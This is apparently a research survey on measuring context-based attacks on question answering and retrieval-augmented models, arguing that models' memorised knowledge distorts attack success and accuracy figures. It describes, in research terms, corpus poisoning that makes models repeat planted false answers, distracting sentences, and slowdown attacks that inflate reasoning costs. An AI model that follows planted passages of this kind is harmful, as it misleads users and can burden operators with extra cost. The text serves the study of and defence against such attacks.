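# Evaluating context-based attacks on question answering when models already know the answers

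## How attacks on the supplied text are measured, and how stored knowledge distorts the result

In question answering with context, a language model receives a question and some text, and has to answer the question from that text. This text, called the context, may be an encyclopedia passage, a page that a search engine has just fetched, an email or a short story. A context-based attack adds to or alters the context but leaves the user's question unchanged. For instance, someone who edits a web page can affect the answers of any system that later reads the page, without changing the system itself.

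Researchers usually measure an attack on the supplied text by counting answers before and after it. The counts are hard to interpret because a language model can also answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model given a passage that names Canberra as the capital of Australia will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital, but it will give the same answer without the passage because the fact appeared many times in its training data. The correct answer therefore does not show whether the model used the passage. This is less of a problem for a question such as when a small town's public library closes on Fridays, because the model probably cannot answer it without the page that lists the opening hours.

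Stored knowledge is what a model can recall from training without any context. Many papers call it parametric knowledge because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with no context. Context dependence is the degree to which a correct answer requires the text, and it is high for the library question and almost zero for the Canberra question.

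Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, shows with a small numerical case why accuracy alone cannot separate the two. Two systems both score 0.60 when they have the text. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The text was worth half the marks to the first system and a tenth of them to the second, yet a table of ordinary accuracies would show a tie. Xia's remedy adds a third measurement, the score when the model receives only the passages that support the answer, and computes

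(score with context − score with no evidence) ÷ (score with supporting passages alone − score with no evidence).

If both systems scored 0.90 with the supporting passages, the first would have recovered 62.5% of the available benefit and the second 25%. The ratio is meaningless when the supporting passages do not raise the score above the closed-book level, which can happen when the model already answers well from memory.

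The main practical setting for context-based attacks is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, puts the best few into the context and has the model answer from those passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives two reasons for this design: a model's knowledge stops when its training does, and models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Retrieved documents help with both problems, but they also give an attacker a way to influence the answer.

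### Attacks that change the answer and attacks that leave it alone

Many context-based attacks try to make the model give a wrong answer, often a particular one. For example, an attacker might plant a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to make the model answer "Sydney". If the model has the right answer in memory, this creates a knowledge conflict, in which the context contradicts stored knowledge. A slowdown attack instead aims to make the model reason for much longer without changing its answer, so that the operator pays more and the user notices at most a delay.

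Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, is used to evaluate both attacks that aim for a wrong answer and attacks that aim for a slow but correct one. A fall in accuracy is a sign of success for an attacker who wants the model to name Sydney as Australia's capital, but a failure for one who wants it to answer "Canberra" slowly.

Answer-changing attacks also have their own measure, attack success rate. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of planted documents, defines it as the fraction of target questions on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The paper counts a success whenever that answer appears anywhere in the output. In ten comparisons, the researchers' own reading of the outputs gave rates within eight percentage points of the automatic ones. However, the rule would count "Canberra, not Sydney" as a success if the planted answer were "Sydney". *RAG-Stress*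 (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by excluding any output that contains the correct answer as well as the planted one.

A low attack success rate does not imply high accuracy, because a model under attack may give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted, or decline to answer. *TRIS* (2026) reports both measures for several defences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. One defence, at an aggressive setting, reduced attack success to 1%, but only 5% of its answers were correct. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system with an attack success rate of exactly zero. The system checks each sentence of an answer against its cited evidence and withdraws the answer if the evidence does not confirm it. This check withdrew answers on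 76% of queries overall, and on 73% of the clean records.

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, in units called reasoning tokens, which providers often hide from the user but still charge for. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a slowdown attack by dividing the number of reasoning tokens a model generates with the altered context by the number it generates with the original. If a model normally uses 500 tokens on the Canberra question and uses 5,000 after the attack, the ratio is 10. The ratio doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so *OverThink* also reports accuracy, using a second language model to compare the claims in each answer with the reference facts.

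### Splitting a score into known and unknown questions

Suppose a researcher first puts every question to the model with no context, and sorts the questions by the result. Those with a correct answer are known and the rest are unknown. Let k be the known share, which is simply the closed-book accuracy written as a fraction. Any rate over the whole set, whether accuracy or attack success, is then a weighted average:

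observed rate = k × (rate on known questions) + (1 − k) × (rate on unknown questions).

This arithmetic holds for any attack and any defence. The observed rate equals the unknown-question rate minus k times the gap between the two groups' rates. If the attack works equally well on both groups, k drops out and stored knowledge does not distort the measurement. The wider the gap, the more the observed rate depends on which questions the researcher chose.

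A question counts as "known" if the model answered it correctly once without help, which can also happen by luck. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), which sorts questions this way for each model it tests, acknowledges that guesses may have enlarged the known group. The problem is worst for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that had learned nothing would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, and those questions would be counted as known. The paper's survey of earlier work found that most studies had evaluated all their questions together, without separating known from unknown ones.

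The value of k depends on both the model and the question set, and it varies widely. Zhou and colleagues gave 1,000 English medical-exam questions to fifteen systems without any documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 541. For a single model, k can vary as much between question sets. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Mistral-7B's closed-book accuracy ranged from 24.2% on the hardest of six benchmarks to 73.0% on the easiest. If an attack study doesn't report closed-book accuracy, readers can't tell where in such a range its questions fall.

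### An invented example: a defence that deletes the passage

A filtering defence uses a model to cut the context down to what seems relevant before a model answers the question. The aim is to remove the attacker's text and keep the useful text. The following example uses invented numbers and a filter so bad that it deletes the needed passage every time.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and already knows the answers to 80, which it gets right whatever the context contains. It answers 15 of the other 20 correctly by reading the passage, so its accuracy without the filter is 95%. With the filter on, it loses those 15 answers but keeps the 80 from memory, and its accuracy falls to 80%. If the model knew none of the 100 answers but read equally well, getting three in four right, the filter would reduce its accuracy from 75% to zero.

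| Invented figures | 80 of 100 known | None known |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the passage | 95 | 75 |
| Correct after the filter deletes it | 80 | 0 |
| Apparent cost of the filter | 15 points | 75 points |

The filter does the same damage in both columns, but a paper might well describe the result in the first as a reasonable trade of some accuracy for protection. The measured loss is the loss on unknown questions multiplied by their share of the set, (1 − k), so a set with 95% known questions would show a drop of less than four points.

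After the filter, accuracy in the table's first column is 80, exactly what the model scores with no context. Only someone who has run the closed-book test would notice this warning sign. It is therefore useful to compare a suspicious defence's accuracy with closed-book accuracy as well as with undefended accuracy. If the defended and closed-book scores are the same, the context made no difference to accuracy. A no-context run takes little compute, and some benchmarks outside security already include one. For example, *GACC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models compress long texts, has a closed-book prompt that asks for an answer from existing knowledge.

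The same comparison can show that an alteration did less than its designers intended. In *RAGStress*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) degraded a collection of documents in four ways and tested five models on multiple-choice questions. One treatment replaced each document's content with filler on the same topic, meant to be uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% with no documents, 98.6% with clean ones, and between 89.1% and 96.7% with the filler. The filler most likely still gave the answer away, because a model that had discarded it should have scored near 42%. Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models find off-topic content easier to discard than fluent misinformation would not explain such high scores. If the filler did give the answer away, the small drop is weak evidence that models cope well when useful text is missing.

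### An invented example: poison that works better on unfamiliar questions

The second example, also with invented numbers, concerns attack success rate. An attacker plants false passages. The model repeats the planted answer 30% of the time on questions it knows and 90% of the time on questions it does not know. On the unknown questions, it has no stored answer to weigh against the passage.

On a set where k = 0.8, the overall rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42%. On a set where k = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78%. The attack, the model and the model's behaviour on each kind of question are the same for both sets. Two research groups using different question sets could publish these figures and disagree about whether the attack is a moderate or severe threat.

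Each figure is accurate for its own set of questions. If a system's users ask familiar questions four times out of five, 42% is the rate they will see. But for a system that exists because the model does not know the answers, such as a search tool for a company's internal documents, the relevant rate is close to 90%.

The overall attack success rate and k, the share of questions a model already knows, don't determine the separate rates for known and unknown questions. If the overall rate is 42% and k = 0.8, the rate on known questions could be anywhere from 27.5% to 52.5%, and the rate on unknown questions anywhere from zero to 100%. Researchers therefore have to report the two groups separately, or at least report the one they care about. Zhou and colleagues report the rate on known questions. They edit a passage to support a chosen wrong answer, then count how often a model adopts that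 answer among the questions it had answered correctly without documents. On the English medical questions, under instructions to treat the documents as the primary source, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer on 21.4% of its 912 known questions and Mistral-7B on 44.2% of its 541. Because these rates describe different sets of questions, Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the closed-book coverage next to the rate.

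There is some evidence that attacks succeed less often when the model already knows the answer, but less evidence for a gap of any particular size, such as 30% against 90%. *CPA-RAG* (2025) attributes some of its failed poisoning attempts to answers the model had already memorised, but this is an after-the-fact explanation, not a controlled comparison. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* did compare known and unknown questions, using distracting text instead of false answers. Among its multiple-choice models, the distracting text reduced accuracy more on unknown questions in nearly every case. However, those models were small and of an older generation, and distracting text is milder than a planted falsehood.

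### Which way the error runs

Answers the model already knows can bias results in different directions, depending on the study. In an answer-changing attack, they lower the success rate and keep accuracy up, so the attack looks weaker than it would on questions that require the text, as in the second invented example.

Researchers will tend to overcount successful slowdown attacks. The attacker aims partly to leave the answer intact, and high accuracy is taken as evidence of this. Suppose the inserted material distracts the model so badly that it stops using the passage altogether. It still answers the Canberra question correctly, so the researcher records a tenfold rise in reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy. On the library question, it would give the wrong closing time. The attack therefore looks harmless to the answer in the Canberra test, and hence stealthier than it is. Kumar and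 colleagues, whose data included SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, noted that a model can often answer such questions without the retrieved text, which makes attacks and defences harder to evaluate. The same problem makes a destructive defence look better than it is, because the case for it also depends on accuracy staying unchanged.

Models do not always fall back on memory when the context fails, although the analysis so far assumes they do. Fasolino tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B under an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs. With three true but irrelevant passages and the strict instruction, it declined to answer in all 147. The study is small, with 37 distinct questions and one model, but 147 refusals in 147 runs are unlikely to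 be due to chance. Under that instruction, a filter that left only irrelevant text would have reduced accuracy to zero despite a k above 0.8, and the harm would have been obvious.

A large store of knowledge also does not guarantee resistance to false text. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 83.1% without documents, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%. When the documents asserted a plausible wrong answer, Qwen3-32B fell to 29.9% and Opus 4.6 only to 74.7%. In this set-up, the false documents must therefore have overturned at least 64% of the answers Qwen3-32B could give from memory.

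## SQuAD and the arrival of models that answer without the passage, 2016 to 2020

When the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) appeared in 2016, it tested reading, because the systems of the time could answer almost none of its questions without the passage. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly drew 536 articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. They paid crowd workers, hired online for short tasks, to write up to five questions on each paragraph. For each question, the worker highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it, called a span. One worker, given a paragraph explaining that precipitation falls under gravity, asked what causes precipitation to fall and marked "gravity".

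The workers produced 107,785 questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided them by article, with 80% of the articles for training and 10% each for development and testing, so systems were evaluated on articles they had not trained on. They scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit by combining the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that the system found. If the reference is "within a cloud" and the system answers "cloud", the F1 score is 67 out of 100, because the scoring ignores "a", "an" and "the". Humans reached an F1 of 86.8, and the paper's own statistical model reached 51.0.

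These early systems chose where in the paragraph the answer started and ended. They had learned this from questions about other articles, and had little chance to store the facts in the test articles. This means that k, the share of questions whose answers a model already knows, was close to zero. A wrong answer almost certainly came from misreading the paragraph or the question.

### Distracting sentences and unanswerable questions

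Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD for an early context-based attack. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that shared words with the question but concerned a different person, place or event, so the original answer stayed correct. Software drafted the sentences, and crowd workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the answer. In the stronger version, the researchers tried each approved sentence on the model and kept the one that lowered its score most, while in the weaker version they picked one at random.

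They tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions. The stronger attack reduced the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4, and the model that scored highest under that attack fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Even the random sentence reduced the average to about 47. In a test of four models, ungrammatical strings of English words reduced the average to 6.7.

Jia and Liang also tested people on the altered paragraphs. People's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence and to 79.5 in the stronger version. The 79.5 figure exaggerates their confusion because the stronger version counts the worst result from up to five altered paragraphs, which includes ordinary mistakes. The models' much larger losses therefore came from poor reading, and Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it.

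Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, traced part of this weakness to SQuAD itself. Every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could pick the closest match without checking that it was right. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, which crowd workers wrote so that the paragraph still contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and also names a 1940 law protecting eagles. A worker asked for the name of the treaty. The tempting wrong answer is the name of the eagle law, and the correct response is to decline to answer.

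The best system scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for humans. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD questions. A system that declined every question would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. When systems answered an unanswerable question, they gave the plausible but wrong answer in the passage about half the time.

In SQuAD 2.0, "unanswerable" means that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. One item asks who discovered the plague bacterium *Y. pestis*, but its paragraph only reports a 2011 finding that the bacterium caused the Black Death. A model that correctly answers "Alexandre Yersin" from memory gets no marks. Unlike the original SQuAD, which rewards stored knowledge, SQuAD 2.0 therefore penalises it on some questions. This hardly mattered in 2018, when the systems had no such facts to recall.

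### Guessing from the wording and recalling a fact

A system can also answer without reading properly by exploiting patterns in the questions or passages. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured this on several datasets by removing the information in either the question or the passage. For the question-only test on SQuAD, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to that passage's questions among them. For the passage-only test, they kept the passages and assigned questions at random.

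| Dataset and measure | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles, accuracy | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What, accuracy | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions, accuracy | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a preposition, the model did slightly better without the story. English grammar usually leaves only a few prepositions that fit a gap, so the question alone reveals a lot about the answer. In Who-did-What, a model picks the person's name missing from a news report, from 3.5 candidates on average. Random choice would get roughly 29% right, but the model got 52.2% without the question.

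Guessing from a question's wording is different from recalling a fact. Nothing in the wording of "What is the capital of Australia?" favours Canberra over Sydney, so a model that answers correctly without context has probably stored the fact. If the subject changes to Austria and the wording stays the same, a model that recalls facts will switch to Vienna, but one that relies on wording still has only the cue to name a city. A lucky guess is also more likely than a recalled fact to change on a second attempt.

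Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed because it left so little room for guessing. But their score of 4.0 came from one model, QANet, which had little factual knowledge, so a different model might still answer the same questions from memory. They already suspected that models tested on Who-did-What had memorised attributes of particular people. The CNN dataset used codes in place of names to prevent this.

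### The first closed-book results

By 2019 researchers were training general language models on large amounts of text, often including Wikipedia, before giving them any particular task. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested what such models had retained. For part of the test, they selected 305 SQuAD questions that make sense without the paragraph and have one-word answers, and rewrote them as sentences with a blank. BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books, got 17.4% of them right, according to *Entities as Experts* (2020). That figure does not apply to SQuAD as a whole, because the selection left out every question that needs its paragraph to make sense.

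In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) went further and had a model answer ordinary questions without any supporting text, which they compared to a closed-book exam. They further trained T5, a Google model trained on web text, on question-answer pairs. The questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches), WebQuestions (also from web searches) and TriviaQA (from quiz websites), but not from SQuAD.

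Larger models answered more questions correctly from memory. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. The best version, which was also trained to restore names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences, reached 61.6%. On WebQuestions it scored 42.8%, slightly above the 42.4% of the best system that looked up its answers. On Natural Questions it scored 35.2%, below the best lookup system's 41.5%.

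T5 could probably answer more questions than these scores indicate. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that 40 were right. Half of those were phrased differently from the reference answers, and the other half were valid answers missing from the reference list. Another 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a source article. Exact matching can therefore understate closed-book accuracy, and hence k.

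But a high closed-book score does not show that a model learned the facts from its general training text. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test and training questions in the same three datasets. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, usually differing by only a word or two. Between 58% and 72% had an answer that also appeared there. The researchers then split each model's score by these types of overlap.

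| Exact match on Natural Questions (%) | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no text | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no text | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, with retrieved text | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART, a Facebook model, got almost nothing right unless the answer had appeared in the training set. A simple program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7%, slightly more than BART. T5 retained some facts from elsewhere, but much of its overall score came from repeated questions. All the models score somewhat lower in the last column than the lack of overlap alone would explain because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, answers absent from the training set tend to be rarer.

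A model can answer without the context whether it learned the answer from an encyclopedia or from a training question, so the source makes little difference to someone testing an attack. The source does matter when a researcher reuses a closed-book score from another paper, because a model that never trained on the benchmark's questions will get fewer answers right.

SQuAD had much less of this overlap. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, found that only about 1% of its test questions repeated a training question. They adapted SQuAD for closed-book testing, which they said nobody had done before, and BART answered 1.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 23.0% to 30.0% on the other three datasets. Further training on the SQuAD passages raised this only to 1.8%, so SQuAD was still a test of reading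 for BART in 2021.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, around sixteen times as many as the largest T5. They warned that training on so much web text caused methodological problems with some test datasets. SQuAD is especially exposed to these problems because its passages come from some of the most heavily linked articles on Wikipedia.

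### What the same question measures now

One question that Jia and Liang attacked was which quarterback was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph names John Elway, and they added a sentence about another quarterback in an invented game. One of the systems tested in 2017 answered with the other quarterback's name. If a 2026 model answers "John Elway", it may have used the paragraph and ignored the added sentence, or it may have recalled from training who won that Super Bowl. The same ambiguity affects the near-perfect SQuAD accuracy that *OverThink* later reported under attack.

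How often this happens depends on how many SQuAD questions a current model can answer without the passage, and there is little published evidence on that. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 500 questions from each of several datasets. Without retrieved documents, the model correctly answered 17.6% of the SQuAD questions, 44.6% of Natural Questions and 63.6% of TriviaQA. Adding the documents raised the SQuAD score to 31.2% but lowered the TriviaQA score to 61.0%.

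There appears to be no published closed-book SQuAD score for a leading commercial model of 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from MuSiQue, another set of questions based on Wikipedia, which require several linked facts. *Hi-Q* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 25.0% of them with no text, against 13.1% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5 wrote search queries for a question, it often filled in a linking name that no document had yet supplied. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and the current strongest would probably score higher.

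The accuracy of open models also varies widely by dataset. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.7% of TriviaQA with no text but only 5.7% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. How often a fact appears in training seems to matter more than how much a model can store. In *NanoKnow* (2026), Gu, Jedidi and Lin studied small models whose training text is public. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the larger of these models were more than twice as accurate on answers that appeared often in that text as on rare ones. Storage space is probably not the limit, since *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

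Llama answers 17.6% of SQuAD questions correctly without the passage. Taken at face value, this suggests that stored knowledge distorts SQuAD results only slightly for a model of that size. If a filter destroyed every passage, the measured loss would still be about 82% of the loss on questions the model can't answer from memory. On TriviaQA, where the model answers 63.6% of questions from memory, it would be about 36%.

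However, the SQuAD figure is likely to be too low for this purpose. Crowd workers wrote the questions with the paragraph in front of them, and many make no sense without it. One question, about which Shakespeare scholar is "currently on the faculty", does not name the university. A model without the passage cannot answer it, even if it has memorized that David Bevington taught at the University of Chicago. In an attack test, the damaged passage may still mention the university, and the model can supply the name from memory. A better control for SQuAD would give the model the article's title but not the paragraph.

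There is some evidence that stored knowledge helps even when the passage is intact. Gu and colleagues divided SQuAD questions by whether the answer appeared in the models' training text. Given the original paragraph, their best model answered 77.9% of the questions whose answers appeared there and 73.7% of the others. Without the paragraph, it answered 22.8% of the first group. The four-point gap between the groups may not be due to memory alone, since questions with common answers may also be easier to read.

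Researchers can roughly recreate the conditions of 2016 by changing the model. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The models could recall almost no facts, yet when given the passage they scored 0.9 to 6.9 percentage points higher on SQuAD than matching models trained on ordinary text. This method helps researchers study reading, but it cannot show how a commercial model that knows the names will behave under attack.

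Most researchers have to take the model as it is and change the test. They can discard questions that models answer without the passage. *RECON* (2026) tried 1,604 new questions on three models this way and removed 190. Researchers can also alter the passage so that a model that reads it gives a different answer from one that relies on memory.

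## Altering the passage to see which source a model follows, 2021 to 2026

If a model reads that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 and is asked whom the country fought in the First World War, it could take the answer "Germany" from the passage or from memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) distinguished the two sources by replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage. A model that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory, because the name no longer appears in the text, while one that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage, because it would not have learned that answer in training.

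Researchers call this method entity substitution. If the substituted name counts as the correct answer, k, the share of questions the model already knows, falls close to zero even for famous facts. In the earlier invented example, accuracy was still 80% after a filter deleted every passage. If the names in those passages had been swapped and replies scored against the new names, the same filter would have reduced accuracy to zero. The method works only if the model follows the altered passages it sees, and often it does not.

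### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues used software to find questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. The software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. They did this for Natural Questions and for NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Their main model was T5, which they first trained to answer such questions from retrieved passages.

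Their measure, the memorisation ratio, covers only questions that the model answers correctly with the original passage. Let p_o be the share of these on which it still gives the original answer after the swap, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. Then

memorisation ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. After the swap, it gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 answers that are neither. The ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. A second model gives 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 that are neither. Its ratio is also 29%, even though the swap has left it almost unable to answer the questions. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the share of answers that are neither.

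The share of replies that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute was large. The T5 model trained on Natural Questions seldom gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer on at most about 20% of questions. The researchers read 40 of the remaining replies and found that 19 named something that was not in the passage. Another five were versions of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", that exact matching had missed.

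Some of this disruption comes from the editing itself. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, so the passage contradicted nothing. T5 still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the replacement at least 15% of the time. People also had more trouble with the swapped passages, picking out the intended answer in 82% of a sample, compared with 91% for the originals.

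### What raised and lowered the ratio

T5's memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in training, and only 1.5% on test questions with new answers. The last figure is weak evidence that T5 read the passages carefully, because Lewis and colleagues had found that it could recall few such answers. The ratio does not require a closed-book test, so it combines questions where T5's memory competed with the passage and questions where it did not.

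Larger models also had higher ratios. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to 50% or more for one with 11 billion. The larger model may have remembered more answers or relied more on its memory. Either would raise the ratio, so the ratio alone does not show which explanation is correct.

T5 ignored altered passages more often when it had been trained on poorly retrieved passages, which often lacked the answer. On familiar questions, it was more likely to adopt a substitute name if the name belonged to a famous person rather than an obscure one, and it kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a word or name replaced a date or number.

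Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unaltered NewsQA questions from 21.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the unaltered training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, probably because the model had been answering some of them from memory.

### Training a model to give both answers

Entity substitution yields one answer per question, so researchers have to infer what the model remembers. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. When the question was which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the memory answer in training was always "Ukraine". The passage answer was "Ukraine" with the original text and "Brazil" when the text named Brazil instead. When the passage was empty or about something else, the model had to give "unanswerable"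 as the passage answer.

On 1,365 swapped test passages, an ordinary T5 gave the passage's answer 66.8% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the two-answer model. A model that trained on the same mixture of passages but gave a single answer scored 85.0%. The improvement therefore came from the extra training passages, and stating a second answer added nothing. All three models were about equally accurate on unaltered passages, at 78% to 79%.

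The two answers usually differed only when the training included every kind of passage. With the full mixture, they were identical on 18% of the swapped test passages. Leaving the empty and irrelevant passages out of training raised this to 92%, and leaving out the swapped passages raised it to nearly 100%.

Even then, the memory answer depended partly on the passage. It should be the same whatever the passage contains, but it was correct 31.1% of the time with an empty passage and 44.7% with a passage whose answer had been swapped. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use hints in the swapped text. The passage could also introduce errors, as when one named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis and the model gave Remak as both its passage answer and its memory answer.

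*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It prompts a model for its own answer while the retrieved text is still in the context, and the paper acknowledges that this differs from an answer given without context. A separate closed-book run is a more reliable way to find out what a model knows.

### The same conflict in different tasks

A model may handle a contradiction differently depending on the task. To test this, Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025; final version at ACL 2026) kept the facts the same and changed the task. They started with questions that have at least two acceptable answers in published sources. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 7,250 questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B,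 a small open model, so the models' scores come from different question sets.

Each question then had three kinds of passage. The first supported the answer the model believed, the second was a real passage supporting the other answer, and the third was a passage GPT-4o had rewritten to make it implausible. For example, if a model believes that flying boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage attributes them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

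The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. In the copying task, the model only has to return the sentence in the passage that answers the question, so Sun and colleagues classify the task as needing no knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-14B, score out of 100 | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the answering sentence (F1) | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
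| Answer from the passage only (accuracy) | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory only (accuracy) | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Combine passage and memory (F1) | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge did not lower scores for copying, but it lowered every other score. GPT-5.2 also did worse under conflict when told to use only its memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible text than with agreeing text.

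Scores drop in the last row of the table partly because the task is harder. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, the model has to give both answers, and giving only one of them earns an F1 of 67. A fifth task imitates RAG by giving models one passage that agrees with their memory and one that contradicts it, and again requires both answers. On this task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible.

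The facts in *Task Matters* are also less settled than who America's enemy was in 1917. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, for which one source emphasises fishing and another lists fields such as medicine and engineering. A model that changes its first answer here has not necessarily made a mistake, so the GPT-5.2 result probably overstates how easily a document would change a model's answer about a well-established fact.

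Mistral-7B's results on the passage-only task conflict. In the main results, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 28.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted its memory. In a separate test that varied how strongly the instruction was worded, its score rose under all three wordings, for example from 44.8% to 57.5% with the neutral one. Sun and colleagues write that the overall pattern held across wordings, but it reversed for this model and task.

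The same study found that a model's stored knowledge can also distort how it marks answers. When GPT-4o judged whether 50 free-text answers matched a reference, its agreement with human markers was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The humans agreed with each other at 0.90. In one case the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o rejected a reply that said the same, because the reply also repeated the altered passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. A study that uses a model to mark answers based on false passages may therefore undercount how often the answering model followed them.

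### When accuracy rises and response to evidence falls

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, applied the idea to whole scientific papers. They changed one fact that determined the answer to a question, such as a method's name or the direction of a result, and updated every mention that depended on it. This produced a pair of documents that supported different answers to the question. They checked each test pair by hand before testing any model.

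They used the pairs to study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student was Qwen3-4B and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset about papers on language processing. The third row of the table below counts only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original paper.

| QASPER questions (%) | Before distillation | Standard distillation | Distillation on document pairs |
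|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct with the altered paper | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Kept the original answer after the change | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
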